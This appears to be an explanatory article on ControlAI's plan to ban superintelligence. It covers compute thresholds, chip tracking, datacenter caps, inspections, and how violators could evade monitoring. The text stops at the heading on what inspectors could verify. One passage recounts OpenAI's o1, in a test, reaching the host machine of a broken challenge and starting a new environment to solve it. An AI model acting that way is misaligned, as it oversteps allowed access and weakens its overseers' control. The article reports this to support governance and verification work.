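# Monitoring and inspecting AI chips and datacenters under ControlAI's "A Narrow Path"

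## What A Narrow Path would limit and why it needs checking

*A Narrow Path* is a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. Superintelligence here means AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks. Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published the plan in October 2024. Miotti founded and directs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The plan's premise is that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, so building it would put humanity at risk of extinction. The four writers looked for a response that would solve this problem outright and leave the world stable, with states acting together and none imposing its will on the rest.

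ControlAI has since taken the idea to legislators. On its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, it lists more than 125 UK lawmakers as supporters and reports briefing more than 400 lawmakers across four countries. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that seek such a ban, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Such a law has to define what it forbids in terms an outsider can check, and much of the plan's method for doing so relies on measuring computing power.

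The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to stop the development of AI that nobody can control. Phase 1, Stability, would add international bodies, including a monitoring agency and a joint laboratory, to keep rivalry between states or secret work by rogue groups from undermining national limits. Phase 2, Flourishing, would use the time gained to develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and then build powerful AI that stays under human control.

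*A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called the number "a forcing function". With a fixed period, whoever drafts the policy has to ask whether all the measures together would actually prevent superintelligence for that long. Miotti compared this to working through a mathematical proof, as opposed to having a general feeling that a measure might help on the margin. The case for 20 years rather than five or 50 is looser. It is that governments move slowly, international institutions take a long time to build, and planners underestimate how long things take. The plan predicted that superintelligence was three to 15 years away. On that forecast, the ban would have to hold for years after somebody could otherwise have built superintelligence, and it would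 most need checking during those years.

### The four safety conditions

Phase 0 rests on four conditions, which ControlAI also sets out as prohibitions in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for policymakers:

- no AIs that improve other AIs;
- no AIs that can break out of their environment;
- no "unbounded" AIs, meaning systems whose developers cannot show in advance what they will not do;
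- no superintelligent AIs, which in practice means a limit on general intelligence.

Miotti treats the ban on AIs improving AIs as a precondition for the rest of the plan, since a system that can improve itself or its successor can exceed any limit a regulator has set. To exclude ordinary software, the plan uses the term "found systems" for programs that are produced by mathematical optimisation, as large language models are, and not written by a programmer. The ban covers found systems that improve other found systems. Miotti's example of a clear violation is GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a developer's meetings or to design chips would stay legal. Other uses fall on a spectrum between these, and Miotti acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their own models to speed up their engineers. Miotti would leave the edge cases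 to the courts.

This condition drew the most pointed replies when the plan appeared online. One reader of *A Narrow Path* thought it would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. The plan's defenders answered that the definition covers only a very small part of all AI activity. A second reader replied that ChatGPT, like nearly every useful AI system, runs on numbers found by optimisation. The second reader is right that the definition covers these systems, but the ban applies to using one such system to improve another, so it would not affect most everyday use. The burden would fall on AI developers, because the ban would restrict how they use their own models.

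The ban on breakouts rests on similar reasoning, since limits on an AI system are useless if it can escape them. Miotti's example comes from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in 2024. The testers gave o1 a computer security challenge that was broken and could not be solved as intended. The model gained access to the machine that hosted the challenge, started a fresh environment there and solved it that way. It crossed one boundary but never left the server, and people disagree over whether that counts as breaking out. Miotti sees this disagreement as a reason for outside inspectors, rather than the company, to decide such cases under fixed rules.

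The condition on unbounded AIs borrows from engineering. Bridge builders can say how much traffic a bridge will bear before it opens, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do months after releasing it. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, meets the condition easily because it can do nothing else. Miotti believes general systems could meet it too. A developer might, for instance, prove that a model's training data contained no chemistry. ControlAI's brief would require a "safety case", a robust argument that the AI will not use a capability of concern.

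### Compute as a stand-in for intelligence

The plan ties only the remaining condition, the limit on general intelligence, to compute, which is the computing power used to train or run AI. Most compute comes from AI chips, processors specialised for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100. Two units for measuring compute are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or datacenter computes.

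A datacenter needs roughly a hundred H100s to run at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in the number format common in AI training. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years. A site a hundred times faster would finish in under 12 days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Any legal limit also has to specify a number format, since the same chip performs far more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones.

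Training is the stage at which a developer uses a large body of data to adjust a model's weights, which are its internal numbers. Inference is running the trained model to get answers, and it can be done on the same chips as training.

Regulators would like to limit intelligence directly, but it has no unit of measurement. Training compute serves as a proxy because more of it tends to produce more capable models, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals that rely on this link and finds that they use training compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Among the alternatives, model architecture is hard to quantify, training data quality has no standard measure, and the number of weights rises with compute but is harder to monitor. Compute also has a practical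 advantage because it depends on physical goods from a concentrated supply chain.

In the podcast, Miotti called compute "a very good proxy" for capability and the best available, but added that it is still a proxy and policy cannot always rely on it. Scaling laws are observations, without an underlying theory like those in physics. Developers can use them to expect a stronger model from ten times the compute, but not to predict when a model will match a human programmer or start to persuade people. Better methods can also raise capability while compute stays constant. Miotti cited the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which changed how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training data, and brought large gains without more compute. o1 also got better answers by using more compute for inference, which a limit on training does not count.

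The plan therefore adds a second trigger. Regulators would test AIs on the same tasks that human remote workers do, and a model that outperformed the workers would count as having crossed the compute threshold, however little compute went into it. This would catch a breakthrough in efficiency, but only once a model exists. Miotti conceded that the first versions of such a test would be imperfect and wanted governments to start formalising it.

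Compute monitoring is much less useful for enforcing the other three conditions. When an engineer asks a model to write better training code, the chips perform ordinary inference that looks like any other customer's programming work, and the improved method may then reduce the compute needed for the next training run. One reader of *A Narrow Path* considered it the plan's primary weakness that monitoring large datacenters does not easily block progress in algorithms. Whether a model can break out depends on its abilities and on the security of the software around it, and two runs of the same size can differ completely in both. The size of a run also doesn't show whether the training data contained chemistry. Compute monitoring can at best help a regulator identify which developers to inspect. To enforce these conditions, the regulator needs access to the developers, their records and their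 models.

### Licences and thresholds

For its licensing regime, ControlAI proposes that each country turn its AI safety institute, a government body that so far tests models and gives advice, into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence.

A Narrow Path would require developers to hold a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. To get one, they would have to submit detailed plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proves unacceptably dangerous. Cloud providers and datacenters operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Developers building on a licensed model would need an application licence. This licence would have no FLOP threshold, and approval would be automatic unless the new product made the model significantly more capable.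 In ControlAI's UK version of the brief, the regulator is the AI Security Institute, under the science ministry.

Above its licensing levels, the April 2025 version of *A Narrow Path* bans training runs over 10²⁷ FLOP and datacenters over 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Only four of the eight name any thresholds, and *A Narrow Path* is among the more permissive. The strictest bans training from 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the plan's level. The plan's licensing level is close to existing law, since the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as Scholefield and colleagues note.

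The regulator could withdraw licences, delete AI systems and prosecute offenders. A board would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down. ControlAI wants the prohibitions to apply to models below the thresholds too, which is consistent, since a small model can also help improve another. But a developer who stays under 10²⁵ FLOP does not need a training licence, so the regulator has no occasion to inspect their work. For that developer, the prohibition on AIs improving AIs would depend on internal rules, staff who report breaches and the threat of prosecution.

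### From a compute cap to a wider plan

The tiered structure predates *A Narrow Path*. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) proposed regulating AI development above a "danger threshold" of compute and forbidding it above a higher "moratorium threshold", except by a single international consortium, MAGIC. The consortium would revise the thresholds as new techniques made AI more powerful with the same compute. A month later, their draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), developed the idea using principles from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Bilge, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, had meanwhile drafted another treaty with a joint laboratory and an absolute ban at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

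| Proposal | What it measures | Regulated or licensed above | Banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 2023 | Training run | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | Training run | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | Datacenter | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |

*A Narrow Path* thus set the compute threshold for banning training a thousand times higher than the treaty did, and the threshold for regulation ten thousand times higher. The higher figures fit Miotti's insistence that the target is superintelligence and not AI in general. But the plan's rules are broader than the treaty's, which prohibited superintelligence by name but relied mainly on compute limits. The plan added detailed rules on self-improvement, breakout and unbounded systems, as well as the remote-worker test, the three licences and a limit on a datacenter's total computing speed.

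A Narrow Path also asks for more checking than the draft treaty. Under the treaty, states would report the amount and location of their own large concentrations of AI hardware, but would promise only to negotiate in good faith over letting independent evaluators in. Miotti, who describes the approach he wants as "sometimes not even trust, just verify", argues that competition makes self-reporting insufficient. If a country limits its own AI development while others seem to race ahead, it will start to doubt that the limits are worthwhile, and its safety measures will erode even if the others are in fact complying. Each government therefore needs evidence about what happens inside the others' datacenters.

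## ControlAI's case that chips and datacenters can be monitored

ControlAI argues that governments could get this evidence because AI development depends on things that inspectors can find and count. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, a large building and a lot of electricity. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti added that the chip supply chain depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. ASML builds about 60 of these machines a year and charges $200 million to $400 million for each, so it would be hard to buy one secretly.

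The electricity argument gets stronger as training runs grow. Belfield (2025) estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could be possible by 2030, which is 200 times the size at which the plan would ban training. The site for such a run would be very hard to hide, because it would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents (units of computing speed equal to one H100) and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce.

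Smaller sites are less conspicuous. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them, roughly the number the plan would allow at one site, need about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Many ordinary datacenters use that much. Infrared imaging can detect the heat of an undeclared datacenter, but a power reading cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

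### Compute and uranium

Miotti compares compute to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. All are essential physical inputs with peaceful uses, and few suppliers can produce them in the required form. A regulator can therefore leave most uses alone and track how much exists, who holds it and where. The supply chain for AI chips is even narrower than the nuclear one. A country that wants parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, can often choose between Western, Chinese and Russian suppliers, whereas ASML has no competitor for its most advanced chipmaking machines.

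The comparison with uranium is weaker for monitoring how chips are used. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can measure enrichment from a sample. A chip is physically the same after a forbidden training run as after a month of answering customers' questions, so inspectors who count chips can learn how much training a site could do but not what it has done. Physics also sets how much uranium a bomb needs, while developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The product of training is a file, and someone who copies it gets the finished model without needing the chips that trained it.

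Another difference is that companies had sold AI chips around the world for years before anyone proposed a register, so the register would have to start with a large existing stock, some of it held by unknown owners. Miotti himself cautioned that a nuclear weapon does nothing until a person uses it, whereas developers are building AI agents that act by themselves and may behave like an adversary. That makes the danger greater but does not affect whether inspectors can count chips. Chips may be easier to monitor than uranium in one respect, because a chip could record how its owner uses it.

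### The mechanisms and their readiness

Ansari, of the University of Chester, reviewed the literature on 20 hardware mechanisms and sorted them into four tiers. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working prototypes or products. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and there is no clear way to build the "speculative" ones. The table applies these ratings to the main measures in ControlAI's case.

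| Mechanism | What it observes | Who would operate it | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Each chip's identity, owner and site | Chipmakers and regulators | Near-term |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Chipmakers or regulators | Near-term in software |
| Customer checks | Who rents large amounts of compute | Cloud providers | Near-term |
| On-site inspection | Buildings, chips and records | National or international inspectors | Currently deployable |
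| Datacenter cap | Total computing speed at a site | Regulators and inspectors | Near-term, as an external limit on cluster size |
| On-chip metering | Number of operations performed | Chipmakers and regulators | Requires R&D |

### Tracking chips from factory to site

A register would give every advanced chip an identifier and record its movement from the factory to its datacenter and then its destruction. The small number of factories makes this practical. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, also relies on chip tracking to verify compliance with its limits on training.

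A register can still be wrong if an owner moves chips without reporting it. Location checks address this by timing how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known place. The server sends a coded challenge that only that chip can answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. A dishonest owner can delay the reply, but cannot make the chip appear closer than it is without moving its secret key or having another device answer for it. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could run the software for these checks.

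The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China, would turn some of this into law. It would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by location or by monitoring inventories. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves. These methods differ greatly in strength, since a company's statement relies on the company's honesty.

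The bill is close to passing. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed it along with other restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century.

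The chip industry disputed whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the remark, so this is the recollection of one legislator who wants the act passed. Nvidia's later conduct is consistent with his account, however. On 30 November the company announced that it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI chips to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

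The act would cover only part of what ControlAI needs. It applies to exports, but a ban on superintelligence would also have to cover chips that stay in the United States. The act would establish where a chip is, but not what it computes.

### Cloud providers and inspectors

Cloud providers can see more of how customers use chips. The plan draws on *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), which proposes a customer-identification scheme based on those used in banking. Before renting out large amounts of compute, a provider would establish who the customer is, who ultimately owns the business and what the compute is for. It would then count the customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without reading any data or code. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours at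 40% of an H100's top speed, so a provider could contact the regulator at half that number.

Providers already collect most of the necessary records for billing and fraud detection. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also required them to verify foreign customers' identities, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But no single provider sees the whole run when a customer divides it among several providers or a company uses its own chips.

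The plan would also require a provider or developer to shut a model down if a regulator called for it in an emergency. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* worried that a company would hesitate because a shutdown costs it money, and suggested letting the regulator shut models down directly. The commenter then concluded that the plan intends this eventually, through controls built into chips, and that the duty on companies is a stop-gap until then. Cloud providers already suspend customers' accounts routinely, but a company that runs its own model on its own chips would have to shut down its own model.

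Inspectors can enter sites that no cloud provider controls. They could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, read the power meters and examine records of large training runs. Under the plan, national regulators would inspect domestic sites, and an International AI Safety Commission modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that countries were complying. Ansari rates inspection as deployable because it needs no new technology, but it takes many people, and inspectors cannot observe a site continuously. No international body inspects AI datacenters today. According to Ansari, existing rules and voluntary arrangements in the EU, the United States and the UK have relied on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to check them.

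### The datacenter cap and breakout time

The datacenter cap makes the inspectors' job easier, because they can enforce it by counting chips. Miotti says that governments could start "right now" without new technology, and describes its purpose with a term from nuclear arms control, breakout time. This is how long a violator would need to complete a forbidden training run after starting to cheat. For a single site,

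breakout time = training FLOP ÷ (site speed × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the run actually achieves.

As an illustration, take a site at the plan's cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, with a utilisation of 40%. It performs 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size at which the plan's ban begins, would take 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 7.9 years. Without a cap the time falls quickly:

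| Site speed | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (the cap) | 10,000 | 7.9 years |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 9.5 months |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 1,000,000 | 29 days |

A training threshold alone gives little warning. The developer breaks the rule only when the running total passes 10²⁷ FLOP, and until then the chips may be doing what they would do in a smaller, lawful run. At the largest site in the table, a regulator who inspects every two months could miss the whole run. With a cap, a violator who stayed within it would have to train for almost eight years, through dozens of inspections. Bringing in more chips to go faster would itself be a violation, which inspectors could see before the run was finished. Finishing in one year would take almost 80,000 H100s, eight times the permitted number.

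The same formula shows how complete the chip register has to be. *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed deal between the United States and China in which auditors at factories and datacenters would account for at least 98.5% of China's chips. A fixed percentage gives less protection as the total stock grows. If a country had a million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be 15,000 chips, which together would need more than five years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If it had ten million, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000 chips, which would need about six months.

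These times depend on the assumptions. At full utilisation the capped site would finish in a little over three years. If better methods achieved the same capability with a tenth of the compute, the site would need less than ten months, and regulators would have to lower the cap to restore the original margin. The formula also covers only one site, but a violator might spread a run over several.

The cap would be a large change from current practice. Executive Order 14110 only required reports on clusters, and only on those above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, ten times the plan's limit. Miotti called the limit "pretty high" in 2024, but AI companies already operate sites far above it and would have to shrink or divide them. The cap restricts the size of each site but not the number of sites, and ControlAI does not want to stop construction as such. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*,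 reject a ban on new US datacenters because it would not directly address the risks of AI.

A proposal published in September 2026 would choose a breakout time of two to three years and set all other limits to achieve it, rather than fixing compute limits first and working out the breakout time from them. It is based on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Breakout time would be measured from the best AI that anyone may lawfully have, because a violator could build on that model and use it to speed up the research. A pause that permitted stronger models would therefore have to permit fewer chips. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the overseers could lower the limit on model strength or on chips, or order the deletion of existing models.

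This addresses a weakness in the one-site calculation, which assumes that the violator trains a model from scratch using known methods. An inspector can establish a site's speed by counting chips, but nobody can measure how many months separate a permitted model from a dangerous one, so that has to be a judgment. The proposal therefore aims for a gap of three years, in the hope that the true gap is at least one. A chip cap could be the enforceable part of the proposal, with regular reviews to account for better models and methods.

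### On-chip mechanisms

Counting chips does not show what they compute. Miotti hopes that monitoring will eventually be built into the chips themselves, and calls this "the gold standard for mutual verification". A chip could confirm that a training run is authorised and that the developer's licence is still valid, and report how much compute the run has used. Miotti expects this to give much more visibility than governments have over nuclear material, and said in 2024 that researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, were working on such designs.

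Ansari describes three ways to build a meter. The cheapest adapts the H100's existing counters, which record operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware, so they would suit cooperative companies better than a hostile state. The second design spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each holds an allowance that shrinks with use, and the chip stops working properly when it runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, though Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for protection against known attacks. The third design puts a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. The processor would check everything that goes in and out, and erase its secret keys if someone broke the seal. Ansari prefers this design for international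 verification, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most important to a treaty, including on-chip metering, proof of what a training run did and built-in off-switches, are also the least mature. On-chip metering has no functional prototype. The H100's existing secure mode can verify work on a single chip, but the largest training runs use thousands together. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips contained them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Since the plan put superintelligence three to 15 years away in 2024, on-chip monitoring could arrive too late to help in the first and possibly decisive years of a ban.

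Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. If Foster's account of Nvidia is right, companies may be able to do more than they have made public. But a location check that runs in software on existing chips is much easier to build than a meter that a government cannot defeat even when it has the chip in its own laboratory.

Ansari's assessment is more favourable to ControlAI on how secure the chips must be. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a single chip, but doing so for thousands, one at a time, would be impractical. The chips therefore need to show signs of tampering that inspectors can find later, but they need not be impossible to break. The more serious threat is that a state inserts a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

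Equipment outside the chip might allow verification sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in datacenters within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one version, they would install special-purpose verification devices in existing datacenters and build a jointly trusted datacenter to check the results without exposing either side's secrets. This would avoid waiting for a new generation of chips, but the devices and the trusted datacenter still have to be built. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the government coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable datacenter and fund research on verification.

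### Agreement before technology

Miotti does not think governments should wait for any of this. "We shouldn't feel bottlenecked by the technology," he said in the podcast. In his view, political agreement and institutions come first, and once major governments decide to act, they will find the means, beginning with in-person inspections.

The Chip Security Act supports part of this claim. Its sponsors said in May 2025 that the technology for tracking chips already existed, though 19 months later Congress has still not passed the bill. The claim is harder to support for on-chip metering, because even with a treaty in place, new chips would take years to design, manufacture and install. Until then, ControlAI's case depends on the register, the cap and the inspectors.

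Delay also makes monitoring technically harder to set up, because governments can demand a register or a new chip design only while a few companies control production, and China is investing heavily in making its own advanced chips. Ansari therefore wants research on the slowest mechanisms to start before a treaty requires them.

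## Whether forbidden training could escape detection

The 7.9-year breakout time for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run holds for a violator who trains at one declared site, stays within the datacenter cap and uses today's methods. Critics of compute monitoring doubt that a determined violator would do any of this. A violator might hide chips, link several sites, get more out of a lawful model by running it longer, or find an algorithm that needs less compute.

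### Undeclared chips

A register and inspections cover only the chips somebody has declared or found. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding hidden chips harder than tracking new chips or policing known ones. They expect it to be the first of the three to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, because small datacenters look like ordinary buildings.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searches satellite images for datacenters found every site above 10 megawatts and none below. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the plan's limits and the breakout formula.

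| H100-equivalents at one site | Position under the plan | Visibility from outside | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Ten times the cap | Difficult to conceal | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | At the cap | Mostly detectable unless concealed | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | Needs a licence | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings | 79 years |
| 100 | Licensing begins | No distinctive sign | 790 years |

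The cap is therefore close to the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. Outside observation can help enforce the cap, but can do little to enforce licensing, which starts at sites a hundred times smaller. Those small sites are far too slow to finish the run alone, but hidden chips become dangerous if someone conceals a very large site or links many small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their figures rest on public research, but intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

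Outsiders can already learn a lot about large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company documents to catalogue sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. But Epoch AI looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so the catalogue is weak evidence that outsiders could find a hidden site.

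Owners are easier to trace than locations. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably identify the owners of many of the rest, but might leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were all as fast as an H100, a single violator who collected them in one place could finish the run in 29 days. This is an extreme worst case, since the missing chips probably have many owners.

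The usual reply is to track the chips instead of searching for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends this because the chip supply chain is narrow and secret datacenters may be hard to find. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have since drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. If tracking starts at the factory and works, governments have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

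For that search, most other proposals use whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which inspectors make at short notice when they suspect a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten list satellites, aircraft and power monitoring among the plan's measures, but not whistleblowers or challenge inspections. ControlAI could add both without waiting for new technology.

### Training spread over many sites

In distributed training, several sites train the same model and exchange updates. Ten sites at the cap could together finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 9.5 months if coordination did not slow them down. None would break the cap, which does not limit the number of sites.

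Miotti replied on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that distributed training is inefficient, because chips exchange data much more slowly over the internet than within a building. Miotti also wanted an international system to monitor countries and sanction those that cheat, and thought robust monitoring could solve the problem even without on-chip mechanisms.

Distributed training is inefficient, but perhaps not inefficient enough to prevent cheating. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled training over ordinary broadband and found it about a third as efficient as training in one place. At that efficiency, ten capped sites would need about 2.4 years, and 30 sites would bring the time back to 9.5 months. These estimates are a long extrapolation, since the largest published run using these methods was about 2,000 times smaller than 10²⁷ FLOP.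 Ansari considers it unclear whether such methods can keep up with the leading models, but warns that they could make large training runs physically undetectable within a decade.

Sanctions deter only if someone is likely to discover the violation. Rahman recommends chip registers, whistleblower programmes and challenge inspections. A distributed run wastes compute, so it needs more chips in total and is harder to hide if a register covers most of the world's supply. But a register would not reveal a run that used ten declared sites, each of the permitted size. Inspectors could discover such a run only if they knew what the chips were computing or how much data the sites were exchanging.

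Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the exchange of training updates between sites by giving small groups of chips fast connections to one another but very slow ones to the outside. Short text answers to users would still get through, but training updates are much larger. Rahman is more sceptical of limits on bandwidth because newer methods compress the updates and send them less often.

### Gains from inference

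Reasoning models such as o1 gain ability from compute used during inference, which a limit on training compute does not cover. A developer could train a model under licence with 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the amount where the ban begins, and then improve its results by using more compute on each task. The breakout time would offer no protection, because the developer would never carry out a forbidden training run.

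Counting chips still helps if dangerous results take a great deal of inference. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that this much inference may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. But a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. If a model is dangerous with an ordinary amount of inference, regulators would have to monitor very small clusters to control it.

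Miotti conceded that gains from inference challenge compute limits but denied that they invalidate those limits. His main safeguard is the remote-worker test, which measures results and so would detect gains from inference as well as from better training.

An inspector could apply the test before training ends, but only to a declared run and with a wide margin of error. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so the inspector could give each copy the remote workers' tasks and stop the run when the results came close to the workers' own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule with evaluations at regular intervals of training compute. The datacenter cap would help, because a run that lasts almost eight years leaves time for dozens of tests.

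However, a copy from the middle of training may perform worse than the finished system. After the main run, developers usually train a model further on particular tasks, connect it to other software and let it work for longer. The regulator would have to decide how much inference to allow in the test, and a developer could later use more. Barnett also notes that nobody can predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so the inspector would not know how early to stop the training.

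If the test detects a model only after training, ordering the developer to delete it may not be enough. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove to a rival state that it had done so. Barnett therefore expects that regulators would have to monitor the developer's inference from then on, and that even this might fail if someone had already taken a copy.

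### Better algorithms

An early reader of *A Narrow Path* saw its main weakness as progress in algorithms, which datacenter monitoring does not easily block. Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still enforce a limit that better algorithms had made too high.

A ninefold gain in efficiency would cut the time needed at one capped site from 7.9 years to about 10.5 months. If ten sites also pooled their chips without loss, they would need about a month. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. A ninefold gain would take two years at the slowest of those rates and between six and seven months at the fastest.

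The plan has to last for 20 years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for just 10 of them, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, and 16 H100s could train it in a month. The trend may not continue for that long, especially under a ban. But unless it slows a great deal, no fixed limit on chips can stay effective for the full 20 years.

AI could speed up the trend. Barnett writes that AI companies are racing to automate their own research, and warns that a model that could do this might drive rapid progress in algorithms through inference alone. That strengthens ControlAI's case for banning AIs that improve other AIs.

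Regulators could lower the thresholds as methods improve, and the remote-worker test might catch a model that became more capable without more compute. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that licensing would still provide a few years' delay at most, because improving chips and algorithms make training cheaper, until too many people can afford it for governments to police.

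MIRI's researchers accept much the same trend but conclude that governments must restrict the research as well. Their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warns that progress can also come in jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The draft would prohibit research that advances general AI or makes cheating easier to hide. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves.

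*A Narrow Path* would stop developers from using AI to do this research, but its compute limits would not stop people from doing it themselves. This is the most serious of the four objections to a plan that has to last 20 years.

### What inspectors could verify

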